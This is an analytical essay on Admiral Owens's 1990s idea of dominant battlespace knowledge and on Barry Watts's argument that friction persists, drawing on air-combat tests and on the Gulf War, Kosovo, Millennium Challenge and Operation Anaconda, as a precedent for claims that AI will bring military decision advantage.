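# Admiral Owens's Dominant Battlespace Knowledge as a Precedent for AI Decision-Advantage Claims

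## What Owens claimed and how it was meant to work

Dominant battlespace knowledge (DBK) was an American military idea of the 1990s. Its best-known advocate, Admiral William A. Owens of the US Navy, used the term to mean understanding everything of military significance in an area of conflict much better than the opponent does. He expected US forces to achieve this by linking sensors, command networks and precision weapons so that each made the others more effective, an arrangement he called the "system of systems". The idea was part of a wider thesis, the revolution in military affairs (RMA), whose supporters held that information technology was transforming war as armoured forces and nuclear weapons had. Critics answered that confusion and mishap are inherent in war. The dispute is relevant again because armed forces and their suppliers now promise that artificial intelligence will bring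 "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation, decide and act faster or better than an opponent.

Owens commanded the US Sixth Fleet during the 1991 Gulf War and in 1994 became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the US armed forces. Before the Gulf War, analysts had tried to forecast its course by counting each side's men, tanks and aircraft. Afterwards many officers thought these counts had missed what mattered, which was that the coalition could see the battlefield and hit what it saw with precision weapons, while Iraq had lost its view early on. Two prototype JSTARS aircraft, whose radar tracked vehicles over large stretches of ground, gave commanders a view that even Watts, the leading sceptic, called "truly breathtaking" in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), although the coalition also missed a good deal. In March 1993 a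 study group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, promised an information loop of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy" for one side and none at all for the other. An article for the Marine Corps Association traced such "extraordinary claims" to victory in the Gulf and the rapid growth of information technology.

Owens's idea also had a Soviet precursor. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had argued that accurate long-range weapons under electronic control could make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive. The strategist Edward Luttwak maintains that Owens merely renamed Ogarkov's "Reconnaissance-Strike System", which the Soviet Union had lacked the computers to build.

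### Fog and friction

The dispute's terms, friction and fog, come from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), the Prussian soldier whose widow published his unfinished *On War*. He first wrote of friction in an 1806 letter, complaining of how little a gifted officer could achieve in an army with three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. By 1812 he had listed eight sources of friction, including poor knowledge of the enemy, rumour, uncertainty about one's own strength, the difficulty of supply, and the tendency to abandon a good plan at the sight of the battlefield. In *On War* the term roughly covers "the factors that distinguish real war from war on paper". Fog is the part of friction that comes from uncertainty about where forces are, what they are doing and what they intend.

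The historian Eugenia Kiesling, writing in the U.S. Army Combined Arms Center's *Military Review* (2001), found that Clausewitz used the word "fog" four times in *On War* but never in the phrase "fog of war", though most officers associate the phrase with him. Two of the uses refer to the weather. A third compares the twilight in which commanders act to fog or moonlight, and only the fourth describes uncertainty directly, before Clausewitz moves on to the commander's character. Friction, which she found at least thirteen times, is more central to his argument and includes fear, hardship and doubt in the commander's mind as well as the labour of moving an army.

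Kiesling objected to the modern habit of separating friction from fog, so that friction means physical obstacles and fog means missing information. This reduces the commander's mental difficulties to a lack of information, which better sensors might fix. She cited Owens's later book as an example of the hope that they would. Her argument is partly textual, but it also matters in practice, because an army could know much more about its enemy and still be tired, frightened and badly supplied.

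### The system of systems

Owens described the mechanism in his introduction to Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), a collection of essays from the National Defense University. The mechanism starts with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Radar aircraft, satellites, drones and ground sensors would report continuously, in real time and in all weather, on what was happening in and above a wide area. Owens also included in this category the means US forces used to track their own units.

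A sensor report may show that vehicles are moving along a road, but someone still has to work out whose they are, where they are going and which unit should deal with them. Owens assigned that work to what he called advanced C4I (command, control, communications, computer applications and intelligence processing). Computers and staffs would identify targets, turn awareness into understanding, allocate forces and pass the result quickly to the fighting units. In *Visions of the Future*, a July 1995 interview with Washington Technology, he said automatic target recognition should immediately reveal, for example, a Scud missile launcher coming out of a hardened cave in North Korea. He expected much of this technology to come from civilian firms.

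The military then acts on the knowledge with precision force. Owens used the term for any fast and accurate use of force, by infantry as well as bombers. It included guided weapons such as cruise missiles, and also information warfare.

Most of the equipment was already in service or in the budget. Owens thought Pentagon planners, who bought it item by item, had failed to notice what the items would do together. He expected gains where surveillance, processing and precision force overlapped. Combining surveillance with processing would give US forces DBK, a term he stretched to cover everything from automated target recognition to knowledge of an opponent's "operational scheme". Combining processing with precision force would allow "near perfect" mission allocation, because commanders would share DBK with every unit, know at each moment where those units were and what they could do, and give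 each task to the force best suited to it. Combining precision force with surveillance would improve battle assessment, because commanders would learn quickly what a strike had hit and what the loss meant to the enemy.

That assessment would inform the next round of orders, so the advantage would compound. American forces would "operate within the opponent's decision cycle", observing, deciding and striking again before the enemy had finished responding to the previous strike, until the enemy could barely operate.

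Stuart Johnson, one of the editors, illustrated the scheme with the events of October 1994, when Iraq moved divisions towards the Kuwaiti border and the United States rushed ground and air forces to the Gulf to check them. With DBK, Johnson argued, long-range weapons could disrupt or even blunt such an attack before adequate forces had arrived. He also made the case on cost. The defence budget was 35 per cent lower than a decade earlier, and the procurement budget had fallen from more than $120 billion in 1986 to less than $50 billion in 1995. The United States could not afford to replace Cold War weapons one for one, and a force that needed fewer munitions for each target looked like a way to manage on a smaller budget.

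### What Libicki thought the sensors could see

According to Watts, the original idea was that connecting largely existing sensors and weapons would let US forces detect, track and classify most or all of the militarily relevant objects moving within a cube of battlespace 200 nautical miles on a side. The base of that cube would measure about 370 by 370 kilometres, an area slightly larger than England.

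Martin Libicki, the other editor, asked what an optimistic but plausible forecaster should expect in the same square by about 2008. He set a demanding standard. Situation awareness is an accurate picture of where the participants in a fight are, what they are doing and where they will be next. It would let a commander see the tank columns, but targeting a weapon also requires the position of each tank to within the lethal radius of the munition.

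His calculation shows what that would cost in data. Two hundred nautical miles is 370,400 metres, so at a resolution of 0.1 metre each side of the square holds 3,704,000 picture elements. Libicki assumed images in eight spectral bands with eight bits, or one byte, for each band, which makes eight bytes per element:

(370,400 / 0.1)² × 8 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

He put the figure at "almost a hundred trillion bytes", which would fill some 20,000 CD-ROMs even after ten-to-one compression. That is for a single still image, which goes out of date when anything moves. Sending one compressed image an hour would take a link of roughly 24 gigabits per second. Libicki expected processors and storage to keep improving, but the radio spectrum has fundamental limits, and he thought laser links might be necessary.

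His solution was to have the sensors do the sorting. A system would take a cue that something was worth a look, filter out the rest and pinpoint what remained. Software could, for example, search for straight lines, which are common in industrial-age weapons and rare in nature. "Artificial intelligence will replace many human functions in recognizing objects and patterns," he predicted, adding that a good system would have to be very large and that the outcome of large software projects was hard to predict. But anyone who decides in advance where to look can miss an unlikely attack. Libicki's examples were the Inchon landing in Korea and the German offensive in the Ardennes.

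Besides bandwidth, the engineering limit, Libicki named two others, intent and denial. He thought intent posed no great difficulty against an army like Iraq's, since a tank where no tank should be is reason enough to shoot. Guerrillas were harder, because a sensor might pick out a pickup truck from far away, but no plausible wide-area sensor could show whether the people in it were armed and hostile. Forces would still depend largely on human sources for that, and recruiting agents was unlikely to get much easier. Denial meant the enemy's efforts to hide in clutter, use stealth, or attack the sensors. He wrote that AWACS and JSTARS aircraft "radiate like Christmas trees". A shrewd opponent could also spread its forces so thinly that no single target was worth an expensive missile.

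Libicki's forecast accordingly varied by target. He expected US forces to detect the movement of ships, large aircraft, tanks and probably even small Scud launchers in real time, unless the enemy concealed them well. He also expected them to locate missile launches, artillery rounds and most gunfire accurately enough to shoot back. They would probably miss many passive sensors and small, silent weapons such as non-metallic mines, and they could not expect a sensor to distinguish a hostile infantryman from a civilian. The list is impressive but falls short of what Owens had promised a few pages earlier. His definition of DBK included the opponent's plan, which Libicki's sensors could supply only where the enemy's position revealed it.

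### Five objections and Owens's replies

Owens called his vision bold and controversial, and in the 1995 introduction he answered five criticisms of it. He went through them again more briefly in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (Owens, 1996).

Critics argued that any opponent would look for ways around American technology. The United States had put men on the moon, they observed, but the moon, unlike the Vietnamese, had not fought back. Owens agreed that opponents would try but denied that they would necessarily succeed. He argued that earlier military revolutions, such as the German blitzkrieg, had provided an edge that was worth having even though it eventually eroded. He added that his system would help American forces learn and adapt faster than the enemy, which is an advantage when both sides are adapting. This reply assumes much of what was in dispute, since the critics doubted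 whether more information would make an army adapt faster.

A related worry was hacking. Owens conceded that the interdependence that makes a system powerful can also bring it down if an enemy disables a central part. But he argued that the designers were trying to find flaws before anyone else did, that newer equipment such as fibre-optic cable was harder to tap, and that the system had enough redundancy to degrade slowly. The point about cable is weak because ships, aircraft and troops on the move depend on radio, and tapping a line is only one way into a network.

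Others suspected that the system of systems suited only the last war, fought in open desert against an inept enemy who gave the coalition months to prepare. Owens accepted that forces are harder to find in Mogadishu or under jungle canopy than in the desert, but he saw no reason to stop trying, since the new system would still do better than the existing one. This is reasonable as a comparison with existing forces, but it does not address the rest of the objection, that the money and attention would come at the expense of troops trained for close combat.

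Owens conceded the most to critics who said he had ignored fog and friction. "Of course they are correct," he wrote. He accepted that nobody would ever understand a battlefield perfectly, that weapons would sometimes fail, and that troops would make mistakes. But he claimed the system would reduce fog and friction for American forces enough to give them a decisive edge.

The last objection was that nothing needed fixing. Owens replied that the Pentagon agreed on the direction but disagreed about the pace. Most of the programmes already had funding, he said, and the question was whether to move money between them. Earlier reformers had cited the Soviet threat or failure in Vietnam to justify change. Owens cited an opportunity instead, arguing that if the United States moved quickly, it could complete the revolution years, perhaps decades, before any other nation.

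### Absolute and relative claims

Owens made both an absolute claim, that technology can remove all or nearly all of the fog and friction of war, and a relative claim, that it can leave one side with much less of both than its opponent. The two claims need different evidence.

The most famous absolute statement is that American commanders would be able to "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Watts quotes it and cites a report on Owens in the newsletter *Inside the Navy* of 23 January 1995. The report's headline was more tentative, with technology that "may" lift the fog of war and breakthroughs that "could" give forces total command of the battlefield. A newsletter report is weaker evidence of Owens's considered view than his own essay, but the essay also makes absolute claims, including "near perfect" mission allocation and the suggestion that an enemy would be "defeated or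 dead" before finding a way to counter the system.

When pressed, Owens defended the relative claim. In 1995 he wrote that the system of systems "does not promise perfection", and in February 1996 that it did not offer "omniscience or omnipotence". In the later paper he argued that the side that can significantly reduce its own fog and friction relative to its opponent's will win. This is more defensible than a promise of total vision, but it is still a strong claim, because it predicts victory and extends to "any opponent".

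Owens wrote that the edge would last at least as long as the United States had the system and the opponent did not. But he also expected civilian industry to supply much of the technology, which an opponent could buy too, and he never reconciled the two. In the 1995 interview, for example, he predicted that fibre-optic cable would connect about 98 per cent of the world's cities of over 100,000 people by 1998.

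Owens was inconsistent about how much he had established. In the 1995 introduction he called the vision a hypothesis and said that a year of Pentagon analysis supported it, but that much more work was necessary "before we can say it's right or wrong". The passage remains in the revised edition of *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* that Johnson and Libicki published in April 1996. In his February paper, Owens left it out and wrote that the system had already "demonstrated the ability" to reduce fog and friction. The section heading also changed, from a critic's complaint that the system "ignores" fog and friction to a statement that it "reduces" them.

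### *Lifting the Fog of War*

In 2000 Owens, by then chief executive of an information systems company, published *Lifting the Fog of War* with the journalist Ed Offley. The title leans towards the absolute claim that fog can be eliminated. An anonymous critic in Publishers Weekly (2000) found Owens optimistic about eliminating fog and friction altogether, and thought his new job might partly explain this. The critic preferred the book's attack on service parochialism. Owens blamed loyalty to the separate services for incompatible radios and for budget debates about turf, and he proposed a standing joint force whose units would train and operate together permanently. The system of systems had always depended on the services working together, because a navy sensor is of little use to an army battery that cannot receive its reports.

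Owens's budget argument also grew sharper. According to the publisher's description, carried by the bookseller Woodslane, he wanted the Pentagon to invest in computing, communications and satellites instead of spending trillions of dollars on updating obsolete weapons. He also complained that the White House and many in Congress had been set on deep cuts regardless of the effect on security. His tone towards Clausewitz's followers hardened in these years. In 1995 he had conceded that the critics were of course correct, but Watts, who argues that friction is built into combat, quotes him in 2004 as maintaining that the new technologies challenged "all the hoary dictums about the fog and friction of war".

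In *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a 2001 review of the book, Michael Schrage argued that people can reach opposite conclusions about what to do even if the sensors work and everyone sees the same picture. Owens's five difficulties did not include this one. Traders in currencies and shares already have nearly perfect data about their markets, yet for every buyer there is a seller. Schrage expected the armed services, with their different doctrines, to disagree in the same way.

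His military example was an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS crew was watching that airspace with the kind of equipment Owens wanted everywhere. But the crew had rarely trained as a team, air force mission plans rarely included army helicopter flights, the helicopters' identification equipment apparently failed, and an experienced pilot misidentified the helicopters.

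## Theory and air-combat tests: Watts's case that friction persists

Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who had flown fighters over North Vietnam, published *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* in 1996 and revised it in 2004. He asked whether friction is a problem that engineers can solve or, if not, whether technology can at least greatly reduce it for one side. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, encouraged the project but did not share all of its scepticism. Watts records in the first edition that Marshall was open to the possibility that better information would substantially weaken friction, particularly in the conduct of campaigns.

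Watts could not collect evidence from future wars, so he argued indirectly. He looked to economics, biology and physics for limits on knowledge and prediction that engineering has not removed. He then turned to fighter combat, where the US armed forces had run large controlled tests.

### Three sources of friction

Watts listed eight sources of friction from his reading of *On War*: danger, physical exertion, uncertain information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of the enemy, and a poor fit between ends and means. He then reduced these to three that he considered more basic: human physical and cognitive limits, the dispersal of information in space and time, and the nonlinearity of combat, which means a small difference can have a large and unforeseeable effect. He left chance off the shorter list because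 he thought it arose from all three.

The human limits are the easiest to accept, because tired and frightened people notice less and decide worse. Watts cites the historian Douglas Southall Freeman's observation that soldiers in the Confederate Army of Northern Virginia could stand almost anything for four days but nearly always cracked on the fifth. Watts thinks American commanders reached the same limit in 1991. Two armies are a small sample, and he concedes in a note that German armoured units in 1940 kept going for longer because the men napped at every opportunity.

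People also misread good information when they are rested. Watts takes his example from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers could read Japan's top-priority diplomatic code before the attack, but the useful warnings were mixed with false alarms and irrelevant reports, and officers paid attention to what fitted their expectations. News of the attack reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines, yet American commanders there still reacted slowly. They correctly believed that Japan's large carriers were all at Pearl Harbor, but wrongly believed that its Zero fighters could not reach them from Formosa. More reports would have helped only if they had corrected that mistake.

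Watts turned to the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain the dispersal of information. Hayek argued that central planners could never run an economy as well as a market does because they could never gather the knowledge they needed. Even if a planner demanded a full report from everybody, people could not put much of what they know about their own work into words, and some of that knowledge does not exist until they have to make a particular choice. In a market, each person acts on what he or she knows, and prices convey the results to strangers who never learn the reasons.

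Watts thinks a military headquarters has the same problem. Pilots who have flown together for years know how the others will react in an emergency, but could not write that knowledge down for a database. Other facts emerge only later. For example, Western analysts could not settle whether the coalition had crippled Iraq's Republican Guard in 1991 until its surviving units threatened Kuwait again in 1994.

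The comparison works well for skill, intentions and the later effects of a battle. It works less well for the position of a tank, which radar can detect without the crew's cooperation, and Watts accepts that information technology may make explicit knowledge less dispersed. Hayek's argument is also a stronger objection to central direction than to sharing information. In his account, markets succeed because people pass information to each other without going through a central office, and a data link between fighter aircraft is somewhat similar.

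### The logistic map and the limits of prediction

Nonlinearity is a limit on forecasting. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that a vast enough intelligence, knowing every force and the position of every object, could calculate the entire future. Watts saw the same faith in a clockwork world behind the hope of abolishing friction. Against it he cited systems that follow exact rules and yet defeat long-range prediction. One of the simplest is the logistic map:

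x(n+1) = k·x(n)·(1 − x(n))

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, k is a constant between 1 and 4, and each answer goes back into the formula to produce the next. For most values of k, the sequence settles on one number or repeats a cycle. When k is above about 3.57, the sequence can become chaotic, which means it never settles and tiny differences in the starting value grow. With k = 4 and a starting value of 0.300, the first step gives 4 × 0.300 × 0.700 = 0.840. A starting value of 0.301 gives 0.842, and the two sequences then continue as follows.

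| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

A forecast that starts with an error of 0.001 is good for four steps and worthless by the tenth. Small errors in this map double at each step on average, so measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps. If combat behaves like this, no sensor will let a commander predict the end of a campaign from its opening position.

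Awareness of the present, by contrast, is a short-range task, and so was much of what Owens promised. A working radar provides a new reading within seconds or minutes, and each reading corrects the error accumulated since the last, so the commander does not have to calculate the rest of the day from one measurement. Likewise, anyone who could look at the map again every three or four steps would never be far wrong.

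It is also uncertain how far combat resembles the map. Watts's closest evidence is a 1991 computer model by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the model, two forces wear each other down, and each calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces passes a threshold. When Blue started with 500 troops, Red could win with 884 and lose with 1,623, and the winner changed repeatedly in between. When the modellers fixed the reinforcements in advance, the chaos generally disappeared. The chaos therefore came from decisions that responded to the state of the battle, which real commanders make constantly. Dewar and his colleagues warned against presuming that real battles work the same way. Watts was more willing to draw that conclusion, partly because physicists had by then found chaos in many physical systems.

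### The air-combat evidence

Watts used fighter combat because it involves few participants and much advanced technology, and because the armed forces had tested it on instrumented ranges and in simulators. He also doubted that anyone could usefully quantify results above the tactical level, because political aims affect everything at those higher levels.

His best combat data come from Project Red Baron, a US Air Force study of air fighting over South-East Asia. Its analysts reconstructed 112 "decisive" engagements from December 1971 to January 1973, meaning those in which at least one aircraft went down. North Vietnam lost 75 aircraft in them and the United States 37. About 60 per cent of the downed crews were apparently unaware of the attack, and another 21 per cent noticed it too late to defend themselves, for a total of 81 per cent. Erich Hartmann, the German pilot who shot down 352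 aircraft in the Second World War, similarly thought that 80 per cent of his victims never knew he was there.

These figures cover only crews that were shot down. Red Baron's analysts documented 394 engagements between November 1968 and January 1973, most of which ended without a loss, and Watts does not report how many crews in those were equally unaware but survived. The 81 per cent therefore shows how pilots were usually shot down, but not how dangerous it was to be unaware.

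The Air Combat Evaluation (ACEVAL), a controlled test flown over Nevada in the late 1970s, matched F-15s and F-14s against F-5Es that stood in for Soviet MiG-21s. The design required 360 valid engagements, ranging from one against one to four against four. The organisers varied the size and ratio of the forces and which side started with an advantage from ground controllers. Lieutenant Colonel "Shad" Dvorchak, who worked on the analysis, found that human interactions influenced the outcome five times as much as those variables. The rules somewhat favoured that result, because pilots had to identify a target by eye before firing and so lost much of the benefit of long-range missiles.

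A later evaluation relaxed the rule in half of its standard trials, allowing pilots to fire at targets they could not see. From 1981, crews from operational units flew in simulators to test AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range. The plan called for more than 1,200 engagements and around 10,000 simulator sorties. The analysts called situation awareness "the single most important factor affecting engagement outcomes". Watts acknowledges that the side with AMRAAM did better overall, but small differences in awareness most often decided a particular fight. He gives no exchange ratios for the test, so his account does not show how much the missile itself helped.

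Much of the difficulty was in "sorting", the pilots' term for deciding who should attack which opponent. Analysts reviewed about 140 four-against-four fights from ACEVAL and found no case of perfect sorting.

The Joint Tactical Information Distribution System (JTIDS) was aimed at this problem through a data link that shows each pilot where friendly and hostile aircraft are and which targets the rest of the flight has chosen. In a project that ran from September 1993 to September 1994, F-15s with JTIDS flew against much the same combination of F-15s and AWACS radar aircraft that had done well in the Gulf War. According to Watts, the side with JTIDS won by exchange ratios of four to one or better.

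RAND analysed the same project in 2005 and found that, over more than 12,000 sorties, F-15s using Link 16, the network to which JTIDS terminals connect, achieved on average two and a half times the kill ratio of F-15s with voice radio alone, by day and by night. This gain sounds smaller than Watts's figure, but Watts gives the number of opponents lost for each linked aircraft lost, whereas RAND compares the ratio with the link to the ratio without it. A rise from 2:1 to 5:1, for example, is a gain of two and a half times. RAND's figure is the better estimate of what the link added, and Watts probably overstates it when he later writes of a "four- or fivefold advantage". The abstract of RAND's *Network Centric Operations Case Study* puts the gain at "almost threefold" and recommends research on more complex missions.

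British experience supports the same conclusion. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the best Royal Air Force pilots had never done better than a draw against F-15Cs, but that with Link 16 they beat F-15Cs that had only voice radio by about four to one. They had also adopted new tactics, so the link may not explain all of the improvement.

The air data support Watts's claim that friction persists, since pilots kept losing track of one another despite decades of better aircraft and missiles. They also support Owens, because a device that improved awareness brought a large advantage. But Watts goes too far when he infers that friction's "magnitude" had not noticeably diminished between the P-51 of the Second World War and the F-15. The share of losses caused by surprise does not measure the amount of friction. An air force could halve its losses while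 unseen attackers still caused four-fifths of the remainder.

### Is friction too broad to test?

Marshall thought the concept of friction covered too much of war to be a precise tool for analysis. Watts offered his three sources of friction as a partial answer, and each is easier to study than the whole. But he also predicted that whenever technology constrains friction in one area, it will "balloon" in others, often in ways nobody can anticipate. It is hard to imagine a result that would count against this prediction, because a believer can cite a network's failures as evidence of friction and explain its successes by saying that the friction has moved elsewhere.

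Friction also has no unit of measurement. Watts proposed two rough indicators, the time each side takes to decide and the number of workable options it has left, and admitted that they do not capture everything. His narrower claim about fighter combat is stronger because tests could have disproved it. ACEVAL's original premise was that radars and missiles would primarily determine fights beyond visual range, and the AMRAAM trials might have confirmed it.

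At the end of the book Watts goes much further, arguing that anyone who denies that friction will persist must overthrow the second law of thermodynamics and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, among other things. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove. This limit applies to proof from axioms, so it does not explain why a radar operator fails to find a tank.

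The second law of thermodynamics holds that entropy, or disorder, never decreases in an isolated system. An army is not isolated, because it takes in fuel, people and information. It can create order in one place while increasing disorder elsewhere, as a refrigerator does. Watts followed John Boyd, an influential American theorist of air combat, who had noticed that the mathematical measure of information has the same form as the equation for entropy. That similarity does not make the second law apply to military command. Neither the law nor the similarity prevents one side from knowing far more than the other, and Watts's better arguments do not depend on them.

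Watts's reliance on human involvement is easier to defend, but it makes his argument conditional. He held that having "humans in the loop" was enough by itself to make friction impossible to eliminate, and one of his four general propositions about war applies only "so long as" human purposes and frailties remain part of it. If a machine took over sorting, fear and fatigue would matter less to that task, although the enemy would still be unpredictable and some information would still be out of reach. The air tests cannot show how much AI would change this, because they all used human pilots.

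### Where Watts and Owens still disagree

Watts and Owens disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Another of Watts's four propositions is that the difference between the two sides' levels of friction matters most in combat. He dismisses the goal of cutting one's own friction to near zero as "a false issue", but he accepts that technology can shift the balance, and he cites the JTIDS result as proof. This position is close to Owens's relative claim. Watts's evidence counts against the absolute claim, but Owens had already retreated from it. Watts also agreed with Owens that the services had done far less than they could to adapt after the Cold War.

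Owens and Watts still disagree about whether technology reduces friction or mostly moves it elsewhere. Owens expected a real reduction for American forces, while Watts expected networks to create new opportunities for deception, overload people with data and push them to make life-and-death decisions faster. The JTIDS project cannot settle this because its exchange ratios measured only the aircraft each side shot down.

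Watts and Owens also differed on how long an advantage lasts. Watts pointed out that if both sides had JTIDS, both would be better off than before, and the margin between them would again depend on the pilots. Owens accepted that the edge depended on the opponent lacking such a system, but he expected the lead to last a long time.

Watts also thought superior awareness was probably necessary for success in war but certainly not sufficient. A pilot who sees a missile a second before it hits understands the situation very well but has no time to do anything useful about it. Owens, by contrast, assumed that superior awareness would lead directly to victory.

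That step is also a very large change of scale. According to Watts, the biggest fights in the JTIDS project set eight aircraft against eighteen in open sky, and all the pilots had the same simple aim. Owens wanted a comparable advantage over a whole theatre of war, on the ground as well as in the air. Neither man had test data showing that a gain of two and a half times among fighter pilots would carry over to an army looking for infantry in a town.

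## Exercises, wars and procurement from 1991 to 2009

The organisers of the fighter trials could measure the effect of awareness because they decided which pilots had the data link. Nobody controls a war in that way, so the evidence about armies and whole theatres is messier. Sceptics also chose most of the well-known cases. One clear failure refutes the absolute claim that technology can remove fog and friction. But a list of failures cannot show how often networked forces fail, or whether the same troops would have done worse without the network, so it cannot settle the relative claim that networks help.

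### The Gulf War

Owens's supporters can point to the battle of Khafji in late January 1991. Saddam Hussein ordered attacks towards Saudi Arabia, assuming his troops could still move at night. A JSTARS radar aircraft detected at least two brigades on roads in eastern Kuwait, and according to Watts, coalition aircraft hit them so hard that they never reached the border. Saddam did not try again. Watts thinks this failure left him without his only workable strategy, which was to start the ground war early and kill enough coalition soldiers to turn American opinion against the war.

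H. R. McMaster, an army lieutenant colonel who had fought in the war and later became US national security adviser, was less impressed. *Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster, 2003) listed the claim that air power defeated the Khafji attack among "mistaken claims of technological success". Both men can be right, because other Iraqi units had already entered the town of Khafji, and ground troops had to drive them out. The brigades that the radar caught were large formations on desert roads, which Libicki counted among the easier targets.

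The coalition did much worse against targets that Iraq was trying to hide. Aircrews reported destroying mobile Scud launchers in the western desert, the kind of target Owens later expected software to recognise at once, but McMaster notes that these claims were mistaken too. The coalition failed more badly against the nuclear programme. Although it had accurate bombs, Watts reports that by the last days of the war it had identified fewer than half of the sites and had misunderstood how the programme worked. After Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq gave up on plutonium, which requires large reactors that are easy to bomb, and pursued three separate methods of enriching uranium. It dispersed the work, bought parts through front companies and built decoy plants.

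On the second and third nights of the war, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft, and on 25 February bad weather stopped all F-117 strikes. The coalition's chief air planner came to see weather as his "number-one problem", ahead of the Iraqi air force.

Commanders also lost track of their own forces. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition, wanted to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. On the first evening of the ground offensive, the corps with the main role in that attack halted until daybreak, contrary to his intentions. By the fourth day he did not know where his leading forces were. Much of the Republican Guard escaped.

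The contest was nevertheless one-sided. Iraq lost 33 aircraft in air-to-air combat and probably shot down one. Coalition crews flew more than 68,000 armed sorties, while Iraq flew fewer than 1,000. Watts writes that coalition airmen were knee-deep in friction but "the Iraqis drowned in it", and he compares the ground war to a chess game in which one side moves more often than the other. Moving more often is close to what Owens meant by operating within the opponent's decision cycle.

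But Watts sees the same pattern in May 1940, when German armour outpaced the French and British without satellites or computers. The German victory was incomplete in a similar way, since some 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk. Watts concludes that friction may have persisted "relatively undiminished". The comparison shows that an army can gain a large advantage in tempo without Owens's technology. McMaster, following the defence analyst Stephen Biddle, attributes the 1991 result to a combination of Iraqi mistakes, better American equipment and a wide gap in skill, though how much each contributed cannot be determined from one war.

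### The Black Hawks and the meaning of good data

Schrage argues that a clear picture is overrated if the organisations sharing it do not work together. His example is the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, which happened while an AWACS crew was watching the airspace. He relies on an investigation by Scott Snook, an army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire in Grenada. Snook looked for a culprit and found that several small and fairly ordinary lapses had coincided, with no villain or catastrophic equipment failure.

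The accident shows that sensors are not sufficient. It does less damage to Owens's case, because he had complained for years that the services did not train or plan together. Schrage also argues that people with the same data reach opposite conclusions, but the accident fits that argument poorly because the pilots did not even know that army helicopters were flying in the area.

Schrage found better support in Owens's own book, in whose accounts of the Gulf War and Kosovo many of the most serious disputes among commanders and officials were about how to interpret excellent data. More communication can also get in the way. Schrage writes that in 1991 almost everyone who needed a radio had one for the first time. When one of the early battles began, they all tried to talk at once, and it took hours to settle who could speak.

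### Kosovo

In 1999 NATO planned a five-day air campaign to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, but the campaign lasted 78 days. It is a useful test of Owens's promise that commanders would learn quickly what a strike had hit, because investigators could later check on the ground. McMaster gives figures for both the reported hits and what the investigators found.

| Equipment | NATO's initial estimate of losses | Wrecks the assessment team reported |
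|---|---|---|
| Tanks (the estimate includes self-propelled artillery) | 120 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 18 |
| Artillery pieces | more than 450 | 20 |

The wreck count is a minimum, since a withdrawing army can take damaged vehicles with it, but such vehicles are unlikely to account for the whole gap. About 500 of the 3,000 precision weapons hit decoys. The Serbs let reconnaissance aircraft find real targets and then replaced those targets with dummies. They also learned when JSTARS flew and stopped their vehicles at the roadside at those times, because its radar detected movement. The small groups of police and paramilitaries who did most of the killing mixed with civilians, and no aircraft could pick them out.

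NATO still won, although McMaster attributes much of the victory to Russian diplomatic pressure, a Kosovar Albanian offensive and the threat of invasion. The Pentagon's report on the campaign called it a "real-world test" of information superiority and recommended better sensors. McMaster complained that failure had only strengthened the belief that engineering would solve the problem.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

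In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge. It involved about 13,500 people, cost about $250 million and combined troops in the field with computer simulation. One of the ideas it tested was "operational net assessment". McMaster describes this as treating the enemy as a system that analysts could understand fully, so that commanders could calculate even the indirect effects of a strike.

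Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general and an established critic of such ideas, commanded the opposing force, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which left the American side few signals to intercept. He attacked first, with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, his attack sank sixteen ships. The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise under rules that restricted him, and he gave up his command in protest.

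The number of ships lost depends on the simulation's assumptions, and no real fleet had faced such an attack. Van Riper's use of couriers is stronger evidence, because an enemy could use them just as easily in a real war. After the controllers restricted him, the exercise could no longer test the American concept against an opponent who could act freely, so its later stages are poor evidence for either side.

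The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) reported that a new joint warfighting concept that made a similar assumption failed in a wargame in October 2020. General John Hyten, who then held Owens's old post, attributed the failure to the concept's assumption of information dominance like that of 1991.

### Operation Anaconda

In Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, two American infantry battalions fought alongside Afghan and other allies against al Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. US commanders had an unusually good chance to study the battlefield beforehand. For two weeks they concentrated satellites, drones and signals intelligence on an area of ten by ten kilometres, and drones flew over every landing zone four times.

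*Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) reports that before ground contact, US forces had found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions they eventually identified. Most of the fire they took came from positions they had not known about. Some infantry landed almost on top of the enemy, and McMaster adds that they had brought no artillery because planners expected surveillance and air strikes to be enough. The planners had also expected al Qaeda to withdraw, but it fought.

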